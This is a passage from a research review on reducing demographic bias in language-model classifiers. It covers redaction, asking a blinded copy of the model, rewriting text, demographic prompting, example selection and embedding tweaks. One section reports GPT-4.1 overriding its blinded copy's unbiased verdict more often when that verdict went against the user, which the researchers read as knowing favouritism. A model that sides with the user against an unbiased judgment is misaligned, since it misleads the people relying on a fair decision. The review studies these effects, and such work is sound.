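Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant average effect on either model's answers. But the average distance from the blinded decision was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, well above the distances with no intervention. GPT-4.1's answers had shifted too far toward Yes, and Qwen's too far toward No.

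The redaction added a clean copy without removing the original, so the race and gender in the first message could still affect the answer. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models could not discount information already in the conversation. The unusual format may also be partly responsible, because an odd multi-step prompt would probably cause a general shift towards Yes or No whether or not it mentioned race. In either case, an operator cannot get the blinded decision by appending a redacted version to a conversation that already contains the full one.

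### Asking a fresh copy

To keep sensitive details from influencing a model's answer, Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model in a new conversation and returns its answer. They call this self-calling. The first model rewrites the scenario without the sensitive details and sends it through the tool. The copy receives only that text, so a properly removed detail cannot affect its answer. The first model then reads the answer and makes the final decision.

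When use of the tool was optional, the models called it in only a minority of cases. With no instruction about bias, Qwen never called it and GPT-4.1 did so in 3% of cases. When the models were told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When they were asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, the rates were 8% for Qwen and 35% for GPT-4.1. They almost never called it when told not to discriminate. Even with the instruction that worked best for each model, they made about two-thirds of decisions without consulting a blinded copy.

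The models' redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them when told to ignore the information and in 18% when asked to imagine not knowing it. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% and 65% of its calls, respectively, and sometimes stated the race or gender outright. In some calls the models omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

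To find out what self-calling could achieve if these steps worked, the researchers wrote the redacted calls themselves and supplied the copy's answer. They then measured how the model responded to a blinded Yes and to a blinded No, and combined the two:

p(Yes) = p(blinded Yes) × p(Yes after seeing Yes) + p(blinded No) × p(Yes after seeing No)

If the copy answered Yes 60% of the time and the model followed 95% of its answers, whether Yes or No, the final probability of a Yes would be 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59, almost the same as the blinded probability. Both models followed the copy in the great majority of cases. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded decisions than with no intervention, and no race or gender still had a significant effect. In this test, someone else handled the redaction and made sure that the call took place, so the result does not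 describe what the models did when left to manage the process themselves.

A model can also override the copy's answer. Christian and Mazor measured how often this happens in a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dishes, and hid from the copy which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. GPT-4.1 did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). The researchers interpret this difference as knowing favouritism, because the model departed from an unbiased answer it had been given. An auditor cannot establish a motive from the record, but can find each case in which the final answer contradicted the blinded one, which is impossible with an ordinary prompt.

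For a classifier with a fixed question and a known list of attributes to hide, self-calling is unnecessarily elaborate. The operator can redact the text before the model receives it and use the model's decision directly, with no second call and no chance of an override. Self-calling is more useful in open-ended conversations, where nobody knows in advance which details will need hiding, but it makes each answer slower and more expensive.

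### Rewriting the text

Redaction was easy in these scenarios because race and gender appeared only in a few explicit words. Where vocabulary and style act as proxies for race or gender, a language model can rewrite the whole text in a more uniform style before classification.

Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, tested this on 10,000 Tripadvisor reviews of Disneyland parks by visitors from ten countries. They removed named entities, such as places, and then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each review in one of four styles. For every version they trained new classifiers to guess the reviewer's country, and others to predict the star rating. If a rewrite hid the reviewer's origin but kept the opinion, the country classifier would get worse and the rating classifier would not. These are the results for the better of their two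 country classifiers, which would score 25% by always guessing the most common country:

| Version of the reviews | Country guessed correctly (%) | Rating predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| Named entities removed | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Simple English | 39.2 | 57.9 |
| Formal English | 36.9 | 57.8 |
| In the style of an Englishman | 35.6 | 56.8 |
| Neutral English, nationality cues removed | 32.9 | 56.6 |

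Removing named entities had little effect, but the neutral rewrite eliminated about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over the 25% baseline without making rating prediction worse. Much of the signal had been in ordinary vocabulary. For example, the word "queue" appeared in about 13% of British reviews and 1% of American ones before simplification, and in about 1% and 0.1% afterward. Rewriting every review as if an Englishman had written it worked nearly as well, because the classifier can't tell groups apart by a style they all share.

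Some of the loss may reflect shorter texts. Barker and Kazakov cut the original reviews to 100 words but limited the rewrites to 50 tokens, which leaves less room for clues of any kind. Some clues also remained or returned. Removing named entities missed "Matterhorn", a ride at the California park, and the word became more useful to the classifier once plainer clues had gone. The formal rewrites reintroduced hints of Paris after the word had been deleted. The study measured how well a classifier could recover a reviewer's country, so its results do not show whether rewriting would narrow a gap in decisions such as hiring.

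Rewriting is less effective when the unwanted information is spread through the meaning of the text. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to remove all sign of whether an Amazon review was positive or negative while keeping everything else, a task they chose because it was hard. A classifier trained on the original reviews identified the sentiment 88.5% of the time. After the best rewriting method, in which GPT-4 listed the revealing passages before rewriting them, a new classifier was still right 75.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. When three people rewrote a smaller sample by hand, accuracy was still 80%. Demographic clues may be easier to isolate than sentiment, but these results are a reason not to assume that a text is free of them just because a capable model or a careful person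 has edited it.

Rewriting can add a demographic signal. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, language models wrote German resumes from identical anonymous job profiles paired with different names. After the resumes were anonymised, a simple classifier could still tell those written for men from those written for women 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Because the profiles were identical, the models must have introduced the difference. The main clue was that they more often called a woman a *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, and a man a *Fachmann*, a near-synonym. An operator who wants a neutral rewrite should therefore remove the name before passing the text to the rewriting model.

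Standardising people's language also does harm that accuracy figures don't measure. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when models changed their dialect to standard English. Using the rewrite only as input to the classifier would avoid this hurt, and it might help, because the models in Törnberg's study rated the same content much lower when it was in African American Vernacular English. But it would still make one group's way of writing the standard for everyone.

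### What redaction leaves behind

The details that remain after redaction are often ordinary parts of an application. Tan and colleagues removed cultural markers from anonymous Singaporean resumes one type at a time. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly while the list of spoken languages remained, but its F1 score fell from about 0.97 to 0.13 when they removed that list too. Its gender predictions depended more on activities, volunteering and hobbies. This seems to suggest that deleting the language field would be a simple way to hide ethnicity.

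*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested that idea. Tan and colleagues had always removed languages last, so their experiment could not show how much the other markers would reveal alone. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 resumes for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied a short section on community work and interests. Nine open-weight models chose one of five backgrounds or answered that they could not tell. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, and accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the cues were faintest. An employer can delete a language field by rule, but removing clues from prose means rewriting or cutting whole passages, some of which may be relevant to the job.

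A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao also had the models score the resumes from 0 to 100, and the average effect of a minority background compared with an Anglo one was less than 0.13 points. But all the candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them, so the test left little room for discrimination to appear.

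Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses and measured how often each group got the top score for a job. Averaged across 18 models, the gap between the best and worst groups was 6.3 percentage points when the models gave only a score. Resumes with markers of Chinese men tended to rank highest and those with markers of Malay women lowest. If only top scorers are shortlisted, a single point can decide who gets through. The markers could carry some relevant information, since a robotics club may suggest technical skill. But the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested when resumes differed only in the stated language, which no job required.

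Explicit and implicit cues can also produce very different behaviour in the same model. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that Gallegos and colleagues used, where the correct answer is often "Unknown". It replaced labels such as "old man" with "Person A" and added a background line, for instance that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin. It used only the 60 of 140 candidate cues that human annotators reliably linked to a group. No cue for race met that standard, so the benchmark covers age, gender, religion, region, economic status and caste.

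The researchers compared these questions with the explicit originals under three kinds of prompt. The safety prompt contained an instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. The few-shot prompt added five worked examples from the dataset. The table gives average bias scores for eight open-weight models on questions that could not be answered from the text, where 0 means no leaning towards the stereotype and 1 means the model always gave the stereotyped answer.

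| Prompt | Explicit labels | Implicit cues |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Safety prompt | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Without mitigation, these models correctly answered "Unknown" to 87% of the explicit questions but only 27% of the implicit ones. When the background line contained an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a folder, accuracy was at least 93%, so the extra line alone did not cause the drop. Three closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini, did better. They also answered "Unknown" less often with implicit cues, but their bias scores stayed at 0.10 or below.

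The two mitigation prompts helped at least partly by teaching the models when to decline. The safety prompt told them to answer "Unknown" if the text was insufficient, and the worked examples raised accuracy on the implicit questions to 89%. The models made far fewer errors with worked examples, but the published averages imply that about 79% of those errors followed the stereotype, compared with about 71% before mitigation. As with self-debiasing on BBQ, much of this gain would not carry over to yes-or-no hiring decisions.

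Bias remained highest for caste. With implicit cues, the average caste bias score fell from 0.60 without mitigation to 0.23 with worked examples, compared with less than 0.10 for every other category. In Llama 3.3 70B, the caste score remained at 0.56.

Implicit cues had much less influence when the text contained the answer. The average bias score for the open-weight models was then only 0.03, which suggests that cues matter most when the text provides little other relevant information. With explicit labels, some models over-compensated even when the text contained the answer. Mistral 7B scored −0.64 for region, meaning that its errors ran strongly against the stereotype. It did not over-compensate in this way with implicit cues for region. If explicit labels trigger a correction that subtler cues do not, deleting the label could remove the correction and leave the stereotype in place. Vedula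 and colleagues did not test prompts containing both a label and a cue, so an operator would need to compare decisions before and after redaction to check for this effect.

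## Adding demographic facts and balanced examples to the prompt

Hiding a group label makes sense if the label should not affect the decision. Some researchers instead add the label, because a model cannot account for differences between groups without information about the person's group. Others change the worked examples in the prompt and leave the description of the person as it is.

### Why state the group at all

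The same evidence can mean different things in different groups. Under World Health Organization thresholds, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but indicates anaemia in a man, so a classifier that isn't given the patient's sex will misjudge one of them. Similarly, a slur may be an insult from an outsider but a friendly greeting within the group it names. People from different backgrounds also disagree about which comments are offensive.

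The demographic facts added to a prompt may describe the text's author, its subject, or the annotator whose judgment the classifier should reproduce, depending on the task. Most of the research concerns annotators, and the technique is called sociodemographic prompting. In a typical example, *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) gives the model a definition of hate speech and the annotator's attributes, then asks for the label that this annotator would probably choose.

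A demographic label in the prompt can invoke a stereotype. A model's training text may contain far more of what other people have written about Black women than information about how Black women rate Reddit comments. In a hiring or lending prompt, the label also gives the model another basis for discrimination.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that classifiers trained on both the text and annotators' socio-demographic attributes detected hate speech and toxicity better than classifiers trained on the text alone. But those classifiers learned from real judgments by members of each group, whereas a prompt supplies only the group's name, so the model has to infer how members would judge the text.

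### Asking for a group's judgment

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from a demographically representative American sample, in which people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails from 1 to 5. For each text and group they computed

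prediction error = |model's rating − group's average rating|

With no label in the prompt, all nine models matched White annotators' ratings more closely than those of Black or Asian annotators on both tasks. Some of this gap may be a statistical artefact, because a representative sample contains fewer Black and Asian people. Their average for each text is therefore based on fewer ratings and is noisier, which produces larger errors even for an unbiased model.

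That problem matters less for the main test, which measured errors against the same average ratings with and without a label. Sun and colleagues asked the models how offensive or polite a person of a given race or gender would find the text. Adding the race label improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Black annotators' offensiveness ratings but made no difference to GPT-4's, and it made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. GPT-3.5 also refused fairly often to rate texts when the prompt named Black people, so its results leave out those texts.

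*Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (Draetta, Lo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographic labels changed models' decisions. Five small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) classified 627 social media posts as offensive or not, prompted to adopt the gender, race and politics of each of 176 annotators. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the five, the decision with all three traits matched the decision with none in 97.5% of cases. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.779 without demographics and 0.788 with race and politics. Gemma and Qwen gained 0.011 and 0.003 from their best combinations of traits. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ministral's score fell from 0.579 to below 0.53 with every combination.

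Llama's small gain looks more like leniency than a change of perspective. Adding race and politics to the prompt corrected 72 labels but made 48 correct labels wrong. On posts that annotators had found harmless, the model gained 57 correct labels and lost 10, but on posts they had found offensive, it gained 15 and lost 38. For example, every annotator found a post that called America trash and blamed immigrants offensive, and the model labelled it offensive without demographic information. With race and politics in the prompt, the model described the post as a political statement and labelled it not offensive.

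Larger comparisons also give mixed results. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), adding one to three demographic attributes to the prompt improved agreement with human toxicity ratings in four of five models, but mostly did not improve agreement on politeness or offensiveness. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the label distributions of 23 open-weight models with those of real annotator groups on three subjective tasks. Adding demographic profiles moved the models' distributions closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. This shift was largest for offensiveness, where profiles combining several attributes increased it further. Since most annotators belong to majority groups, overall agreement can rise while agreement with minority annotators falls, so anyone using the technique needs to check agreement for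 each group separately.

There is less evidence on labels that describe the subject of a text rather than its annotator. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024) added the person's gender to each biography in an occupation task based on *Bias in Bios*. The effect on fairness was mixed, and in one case the fairness score was misleading. Without the gender labels, Alpaca 13B, a small open model, had no gap in true positive rates between men and women, but only because it failed on almost every biography, with an F1 score of about 2 out of 100. With the labels, its F1 score rose to about 80 and the gap grew to 19 points.

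### Names and interview formats

A subtler cue might not invoke a stereotype that an explicit label does. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested this on five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They stated the group in plain words ("a Hispanic woman"), gave it as a category and value, or implied it through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They also varied how the model took on the role, by assigning it directly, asking the model to think of such a person, or supplying a short interview in which the person had already answered questions about their identity.

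Names and interviews produced less stereotyped self-descriptions in all five models. The most extreme contrast was in how often OLMo 2 32B responded to English prompts in another language. It did so for nearly 99% of the self-descriptions when it had to think of an explicitly Hispanic person, and for none with the interview format.

The models also answered 100 opinion survey questions, and the researchers measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real members of each group. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the distance was 0.14 with an explicit label in a direct prompt and 0.12 with an explicit label in an interview format. With a name instead of a label, the distance was 0.14 even in the interview format. A cue that reduces stereotyping therefore does not necessarily make the answers more representative. Names can also suggest things other than a person's demographic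 group. For example, the models sometimes placed people with surnames common among Black Americans, such as Jeanbaptiste, in Paris.

Lutz and colleagues did not test classification. In decisions about people, replacing a demographic label with a name is not a neutral change, because Törnberg's results show that changing the cue can reverse the direction of a bias.

### What the law permits

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer violates it if one of these was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if the employer also had legitimate reasons. The statute also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoff scores, on any of these grounds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the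 same grounds and on marital status and age. Neither statute gives general permission to use these attributes in individual decisions to correct a bias.

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, but separate equality directives prohibit discrimination on those grounds at work. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, process Article 9 data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the European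 Commission proposed extending this permission to more systems and to the organisations that use them, so the rules in force may now differ from the 2024 text.

Under both systems, using group labels to test and repair a classifier is easier to justify than writing an applicant's ethnicity into the prompt used to decide the application.

### How examples shift decisions

Demonstrations, the labelled examples placed in a prompt, can influence a decision without any instruction about fairness, because a language model continues patterns, including those in a list of people and their outcomes. The prompt's designer controls how many examples come from each group (the group mix) and how many have the favourable outcome (the label mix).

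Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, varied both. Their main experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict whether people in Adult, a dataset of American census records from 1994, earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the demographic parity gap between men and women, and the larger of the gaps in their true positive and false positive rates.

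| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Half women, income labels balanced | 0.731 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| All women, income labels balanced | 0.733 | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| All women, all with the same income label | 0.723 | 0.156 | 0.191 |
| Eight women chosen by a search, income labels balanced | 0.779 | 0.066 | 0.109 |

When Hu and colleagues chose examples at random, adding a balanced set to the prompt cut the parity gap by 0.054, and using only women in the set cut it by only another 0.011. Most of the improvement therefore came from having examples at all, although Hu and colleagues conclude that prompts should prioritise the minority group.

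One experiment tested what the model was responding to by changing only the sex stated in the examples. Relabelling a set of women as men raised the parity gap from 0.145 to 0.227, mainly because the model predicted high incomes for more men. Relabelling a set of men as women reduced the gap from 0.203 to 0.168. The stated sex therefore had an effect separate from that of the jobs and education listed with it.

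Giving every example in the prompt the same income label made the model predict high income less often overall, whether that label was high or low. This effect was less intuitive, because a model that simply copied the label mix would have predicted high income more often when every example was a high earner.

The search behind the last row of the table first divides the training data into four sets by sex and income, sorts each set into eight clusters, and keeps the five people closest to the centre of each cluster, which leaves 160 candidates. It then tests groups of candidates as demonstrations on separate validation data. Each group's score gives equal weight to the improvements in F1 score and in an equalised-odds ratio over a prompt without examples. People from high-scoring groups are more likely to enter the next trial, and after ten rounds those with the best average scores go into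 the final prompt.

Examples have a less reliable effect on text. Aguirre and colleagues tested twelve models on classifying biographies, tweet sentiment, and toxic posts aimed at different racial groups. Adding ten random examples improved performance about 70% of the time but made fairness worse about 60% of the time. On the toxic posts, the examples widened the largest racial gap in true positive rates from 15 to 26 points for OpenAI's davinci-003 and narrowed it from 29 to 16 for Google's Flan-UL2. Both models became more accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that davinci-003 had become less fair.

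A demographically representative set of examples worked better than examples drawn only from the group of the person being classified, which was among the least successful strategies. No strategy was best across all models and datasets.

### Optimising a prompt against a fairness score

A designer who can't predict which wording or examples will work can try many and keep the best. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of doing this on Adult, a German credit dataset, and two tasks from newer American census data (income and public health coverage). The protected attribute was always gender.

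- **Optimised instructions.** A language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, receives the resulting selection rates for men and women, and writes a new one. This runs for 100 rounds.
- **Soft prompts.** The designer adds 50 trainable lists of numbers to the model's input instead of words, and adjusts them to shrink the gap between groups while keeping the answers close to the original ones. This requires access to the model's weights.
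- **Chosen examples.** For each person, the program finds similar people of the same sex and labels them with the model's own earlier predictions. It then controls the share of favourable labels separately for women and men, over 36 combinations.
- **Self-refinement.** The model classifies 40 people at once, compares the selection rates, and changes borderline decisions if the gap exceeds 15 points.

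They scored parity as the lower selection rate divided by the higher, so that 1 is perfect, and used a similar ratio for equalised odds. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity | Adult: equalised odds | Newer income data: accuracy | Newer income data: parity | Newer income data: equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
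| Optimised instruction | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Soft prompt | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Chosen examples | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The chosen examples brought selection rates close to parity on both datasets with little loss of accuracy. On the newer income data, though, they increased disparity on another measure, lowering the equalised-odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. With a high enough share of favourable labels for women, Llama 3 8B over-compensated and selected women more often than men. The label mix had this effect consistently only when the examples closely resembled the person being classified.

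Self-refinement, which the researchers used only with larger models, raised Claude 3 Sonnet's parity ratio on Adult from 0.50 to 0.98 but lowered its accuracy from 0.79 to 0.73. On the health coverage task, parity got slightly worse. The method also makes a person's outcome depend on who else is in the batch.

The parity figures are probably too optimistic because Cherepanova and colleagues chose among prompts by their parity on the test set. They did this because they had only 50 labelled examples for validation, which they used to measure accuracy. If about a third of 1,000 test cases are women and the model selects a quarter of those women, chance gives that selection rate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, nearly a tenth of its value. Choosing the best of 100 instructions on the same data therefore partly selects for luck. A fresh test set would show how much of the gain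 was real.

The chosen examples also carry the most legal risk of the four for an American employer, because they deliberately use a different mix of labels for men and women, which is hard to distinguish from using different cutoffs.

Another option is to write a formal definition of fairness into the prompt. Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) do this in *Few-Shot Fairness*, stating, for example, that both groups should have the same probability of the favourable decision. In a revised version with newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, they present twelve people at a time, shuffle the order five times and take a majority vote. This partly solves the problem that a model processing one case has no information about its own selection rates. Group fairness improved in all 72 comparisons, generally with some loss of accuracy.

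Two features of the test made this easier. First, every batch contained three people from each combination of group and true label, so the base rates were equal and parity did not conflict with accuracy. Second, a batch counted as fair if the first group's selection rate exceeded the second's by no more than 20 percentage points. The published formula does not use the absolute difference, so a batch that strongly favoured the second group would also pass. A model that follows a definition under these conditions may fail when base rates differ, or when the definition depends on true positive rates, which the model cannot calculate without knowing who is qualified.

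### Comparison with conventional methods

These results do not show that prompting is a good way to make the decision. Li and colleagues compared eight prompt-level methods with eight conventional ones on six tasks: Adult by sex and by race, COMPAS reoffending data by sex and by race, and Taiwanese credit card data by sex and by age. The prompt methods gave GPT-4o-mini sixteen examples. They either chose the examples at random, by group and label mix, or with Hu and colleagues' search, or deliberately flipped some of the labels. The conventional methods trained ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, and reduced bias by altering the training data, penalising unfairness during training, correcting decisions afterwards or combining models.

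On test data with natural proportions, the conventional methods had smaller gaps on average than the prompt methods: 48.3% smaller for demographic parity, 59.6% for true positive rates, and 51.6% for the average of the true and false positive gaps. Their accuracy was 11.1% higher in relative terms, or roughly 0.76 against 0.69. About 78% of the customers in the credit dataset did not default, so a classifier that approved everyone would be more accurate than the prompt methods, which averaged 67%.

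Some individual results were better than the averages. On COMPAS by sex, a balanced set of examples produced a parity gap of 0.015, smaller than any conventional method achieved. Its accuracy was 0.640, close to the conventional average of 0.644. But on COMPAS by race, the same kind of balanced set left a gap of 0.551.

Stronger models did not change the result. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two Adult tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. On Adult by sex, GPT-5's parity gap averaged 0.207 across the eight prompt methods, nearly twice the conventional methods' average of 0.108. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training data worked much better than prompting, but it was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any comparison.

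The comparison favours conventional classifiers, which can train on tens of thousands of records, over a prompt that contains sixteen. Cherepanova and colleagues studied the opposite situation, where an organisation has almost no labelled cases. With 50 examples and a fairness constraint, their conventional model reached an accuracy of 0.76 and a parity ratio of 0.57 on Adult. Mistral with chosen examples reached 0.80 and 0.93, although it had the advantage of selection on the test set. Prompt-level methods are therefore most defensible where labelled data is scarce. The search by Hu and colleagues does not fit that case, because it needs a labelled training set, and anyone who has one could train a classifier.

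### What a balanced test set hides

Earlier studies reported much better results for prompts, but they used balanced test sets. When Li and colleagues applied the same methods to random samples of the Adult dataset instead of balanced ones, the parity gap rose by 138.4%, the gap in true positive rates by 49.7%, and the average of the two error-rate gaps by 36.2%.

The rise in the parity gap is expected from arithmetic, but error rates within a group should not depend on how many people of each kind are in the test set. On Adult by sex, the average gap in true positive rates barely changed, going from 0.093 to 0.089. Almost all of the overall increase in the true positive rate gap came from the race task. Some of that increase may be noise, because a random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white.

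The parity gap in Hu and colleagues' results depends heavily on the share of high earners in each group. Their published rates exactly match a test set with 128 people in each combination of sex and income, so the counts can be recovered. On that balanced test set, the classifier given the eight selected examples had a gap of 6.6 points. In the full dataset, about 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners. With those shares, the approval-rate formula from the loan example gives a predicted high-earner rate of 0.883 × 0.30 + 0.367 × 0.70 = 0.522 for men and 0.859 × 0.11 + 0.258 × 0.89 = 0.324 for women, a gap of 19.8 points.

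| | No examples | Eight selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning men predicted to be high earners | 78 of 128 | 113 of 128 |
| Low-earning men predicted to be high earners | 18 of 128 | 47 of 128 |
| High-earning women predicted to be high earners | 37 of 128 | 110 of 128 |
| Low-earning women predicted to be high earners | 2 of 128 | 33 of 128 |
| Parity gap, balanced test set | 22.3 points | 6.6 points |
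| Parity gap, natural proportions | 23.6 points | 19.8 points |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 69% | 78% |
| Accuracy, natural proportions | 83% | 72% |

On the balanced test set, the examples appear to remove 70% of the parity gap and improve accuracy. With natural proportions, they remove 16% of the gap and reduce accuracy to below the 76% that a classifier would get by labeling everyone a low earner. The examples made the model predict high incomes much more often, which raises accuracy when half the people tested are high earners but lowers it when only about a quarter are. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would still rise from 0.16 to 0.62, but many of the additional women selected would be low earners.

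This calculation assumes that the error rates would carry over to the full dataset. Li and colleagues tested the same search themselves on GPT-4o-mini with natural proportions, using only women as examples and balanced labels. The parity gap fell from 0.262 to 0.220, also a reduction of 16%, which supports the calculated result for the gap. Accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.804, so the loss of accuracy may be specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

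## Appending a sentence to the text before embedding it

An embedding-based classifier uses the language model only to convert text into numbers, so the model generates no answer that a fairness instruction could influence. The operator can still change the text before the model converts it, and the easiest change is to append a sentence.

In *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, Uriot (2024) proposed reducing bias by appending a sentence to the text before embedding it. For example, the embedding of "This person is a nurse" may lie closer to words for women than to words for men, because nursing and women often appear together in training text. If the model represents meaning well, adding a sentence saying that the person's gender is unknown should move the embedding to a neutral point and keep the information about the job. The method needs no labelled data or access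 to the model's weights, so it would also work with a commercial embedding service.

### How Uriot measured the bias

Uriot tested 19 models. Thirteen were specialised embedding models with a score on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a public ranking that covers 56 datasets. The rest included five general language models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Uriot looked for stereotypes that link gender to occupations, age to character traits, and wealth to ethnic groups.

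For gender, each text asked for information about a person and named the person's profession. Uriot embedded four versions of each text, one unchanged and three with an appended sentence saying that the person's gender was unknown, that the person was female, or that the person was male.

The projection test looks for a gender direction in the embeddings:

1. Embed twenty pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *she* and *he*, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair.
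2. Find the main directions in which these differences point, and keep the one that best separates the female words from the male words.
3. Measure how far each occupation text lies along that direction.
4. Correlate these positions with human ratings of how male each occupation seems (0.89 for an electrician, 0.16 for a homemaker).

To rule out chance, Uriot compared each correlation with those from 10,000 random directions.

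The word-association test uses similarities between embeddings rather than a direction in the embedding space. For each occupation, Uriot calculated the text's average similarity to a list of female words and to a list of male words. The score is the share of occupations whose text is closer to the list a stereotype would predict, such as the female words for nurses and the male words for miners. A score of 0.5 suggests no consistent bias, and a score of 1 means every occupation follows the stereotype.

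When the text stated the person's gender, Uriot measured the share of occupations closer to the female words, which should be 1 for "female" and 0 for "male". For the gender-unknown sentence, Uriot calculated both the female and male shares and reported the larger. A high figure can therefore mean that the stereotype survived, or that the sentence overcompensated by pushing most occupations to the female side.

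### Over-compensation in embeddings

The published table of word-association results leaves out the models' names, but for gender its rows fall into three patterns.

| Models | Nothing added (share following the stereotype) | Gender unknown (larger of the two shares) | Male (share closer to female words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most biased | 0.94–1.00 | 0.69–0.94 | 0.00 |
| Six others that responded to "male" | 0.42–0.85 | 0.69–1.00 | 0.00–0.33 |
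| Four that did not respond to "male" | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No model came close to 0.5 with the gender-unknown sentence. The nine most biased models were the eight with the highest benchmark scores and an older one, sentence-t5-xl. All nine nevertheless responded perfectly to the statement that the person was male. According to Uriot, only three of the 19 models took the gender-unknown sentence into account: mxbai-embed-large-v1, UAE-Large-V1 and Gemma 2.

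Uriot's interpretation of the high scores as over-compensation fits some models better than others. Seven models scored 1.00 with the gender-unknown sentence. Three of them moved most occupations away from the female words when the text gave the gender as male, so they were responding to the added sentence's content, but they still left every occupation on the female side when it gave the gender as unknown. The other four put every occupation closer to the female words even when the text gave the gender as male, so they seem to have been insensitive to the sentence rather than over-compensating.

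A model can score close to the ideal of 0.5 even if it puts every group on the same side. Uriot's list contains 34 ethnic groups, 19 of them supposed to be stereotyped as poor and 15 as wealthy. A model that placed all 34 closer to the words for wealth would score 15/34, or 0.44. Two models scored exactly 0.44, both with and without a sentence saying that the person's social status was unknown, probably because they put every group on the same side.

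The age results deserve little weight because they appear to contain a copying error. Fifteen consecutive figures for the age-unknown sentence match those for the unmodified text to within 0.01, but are shifted down one row.

### Why stronger models were more biased

A model's word-association bias, averaged over the three kinds of stereotype, correlated at 0.77 with its benchmark ranking. Uriot attributes this to stronger models capturing more intricate relationships, including the one between gender and occupations. Stronger models also separated the female words from the male words more cleanly in the projection test. A model that barely represents gender can't associate it with nursing, so a weak model's low bias score may only mean that it misses subtle relationships in general.

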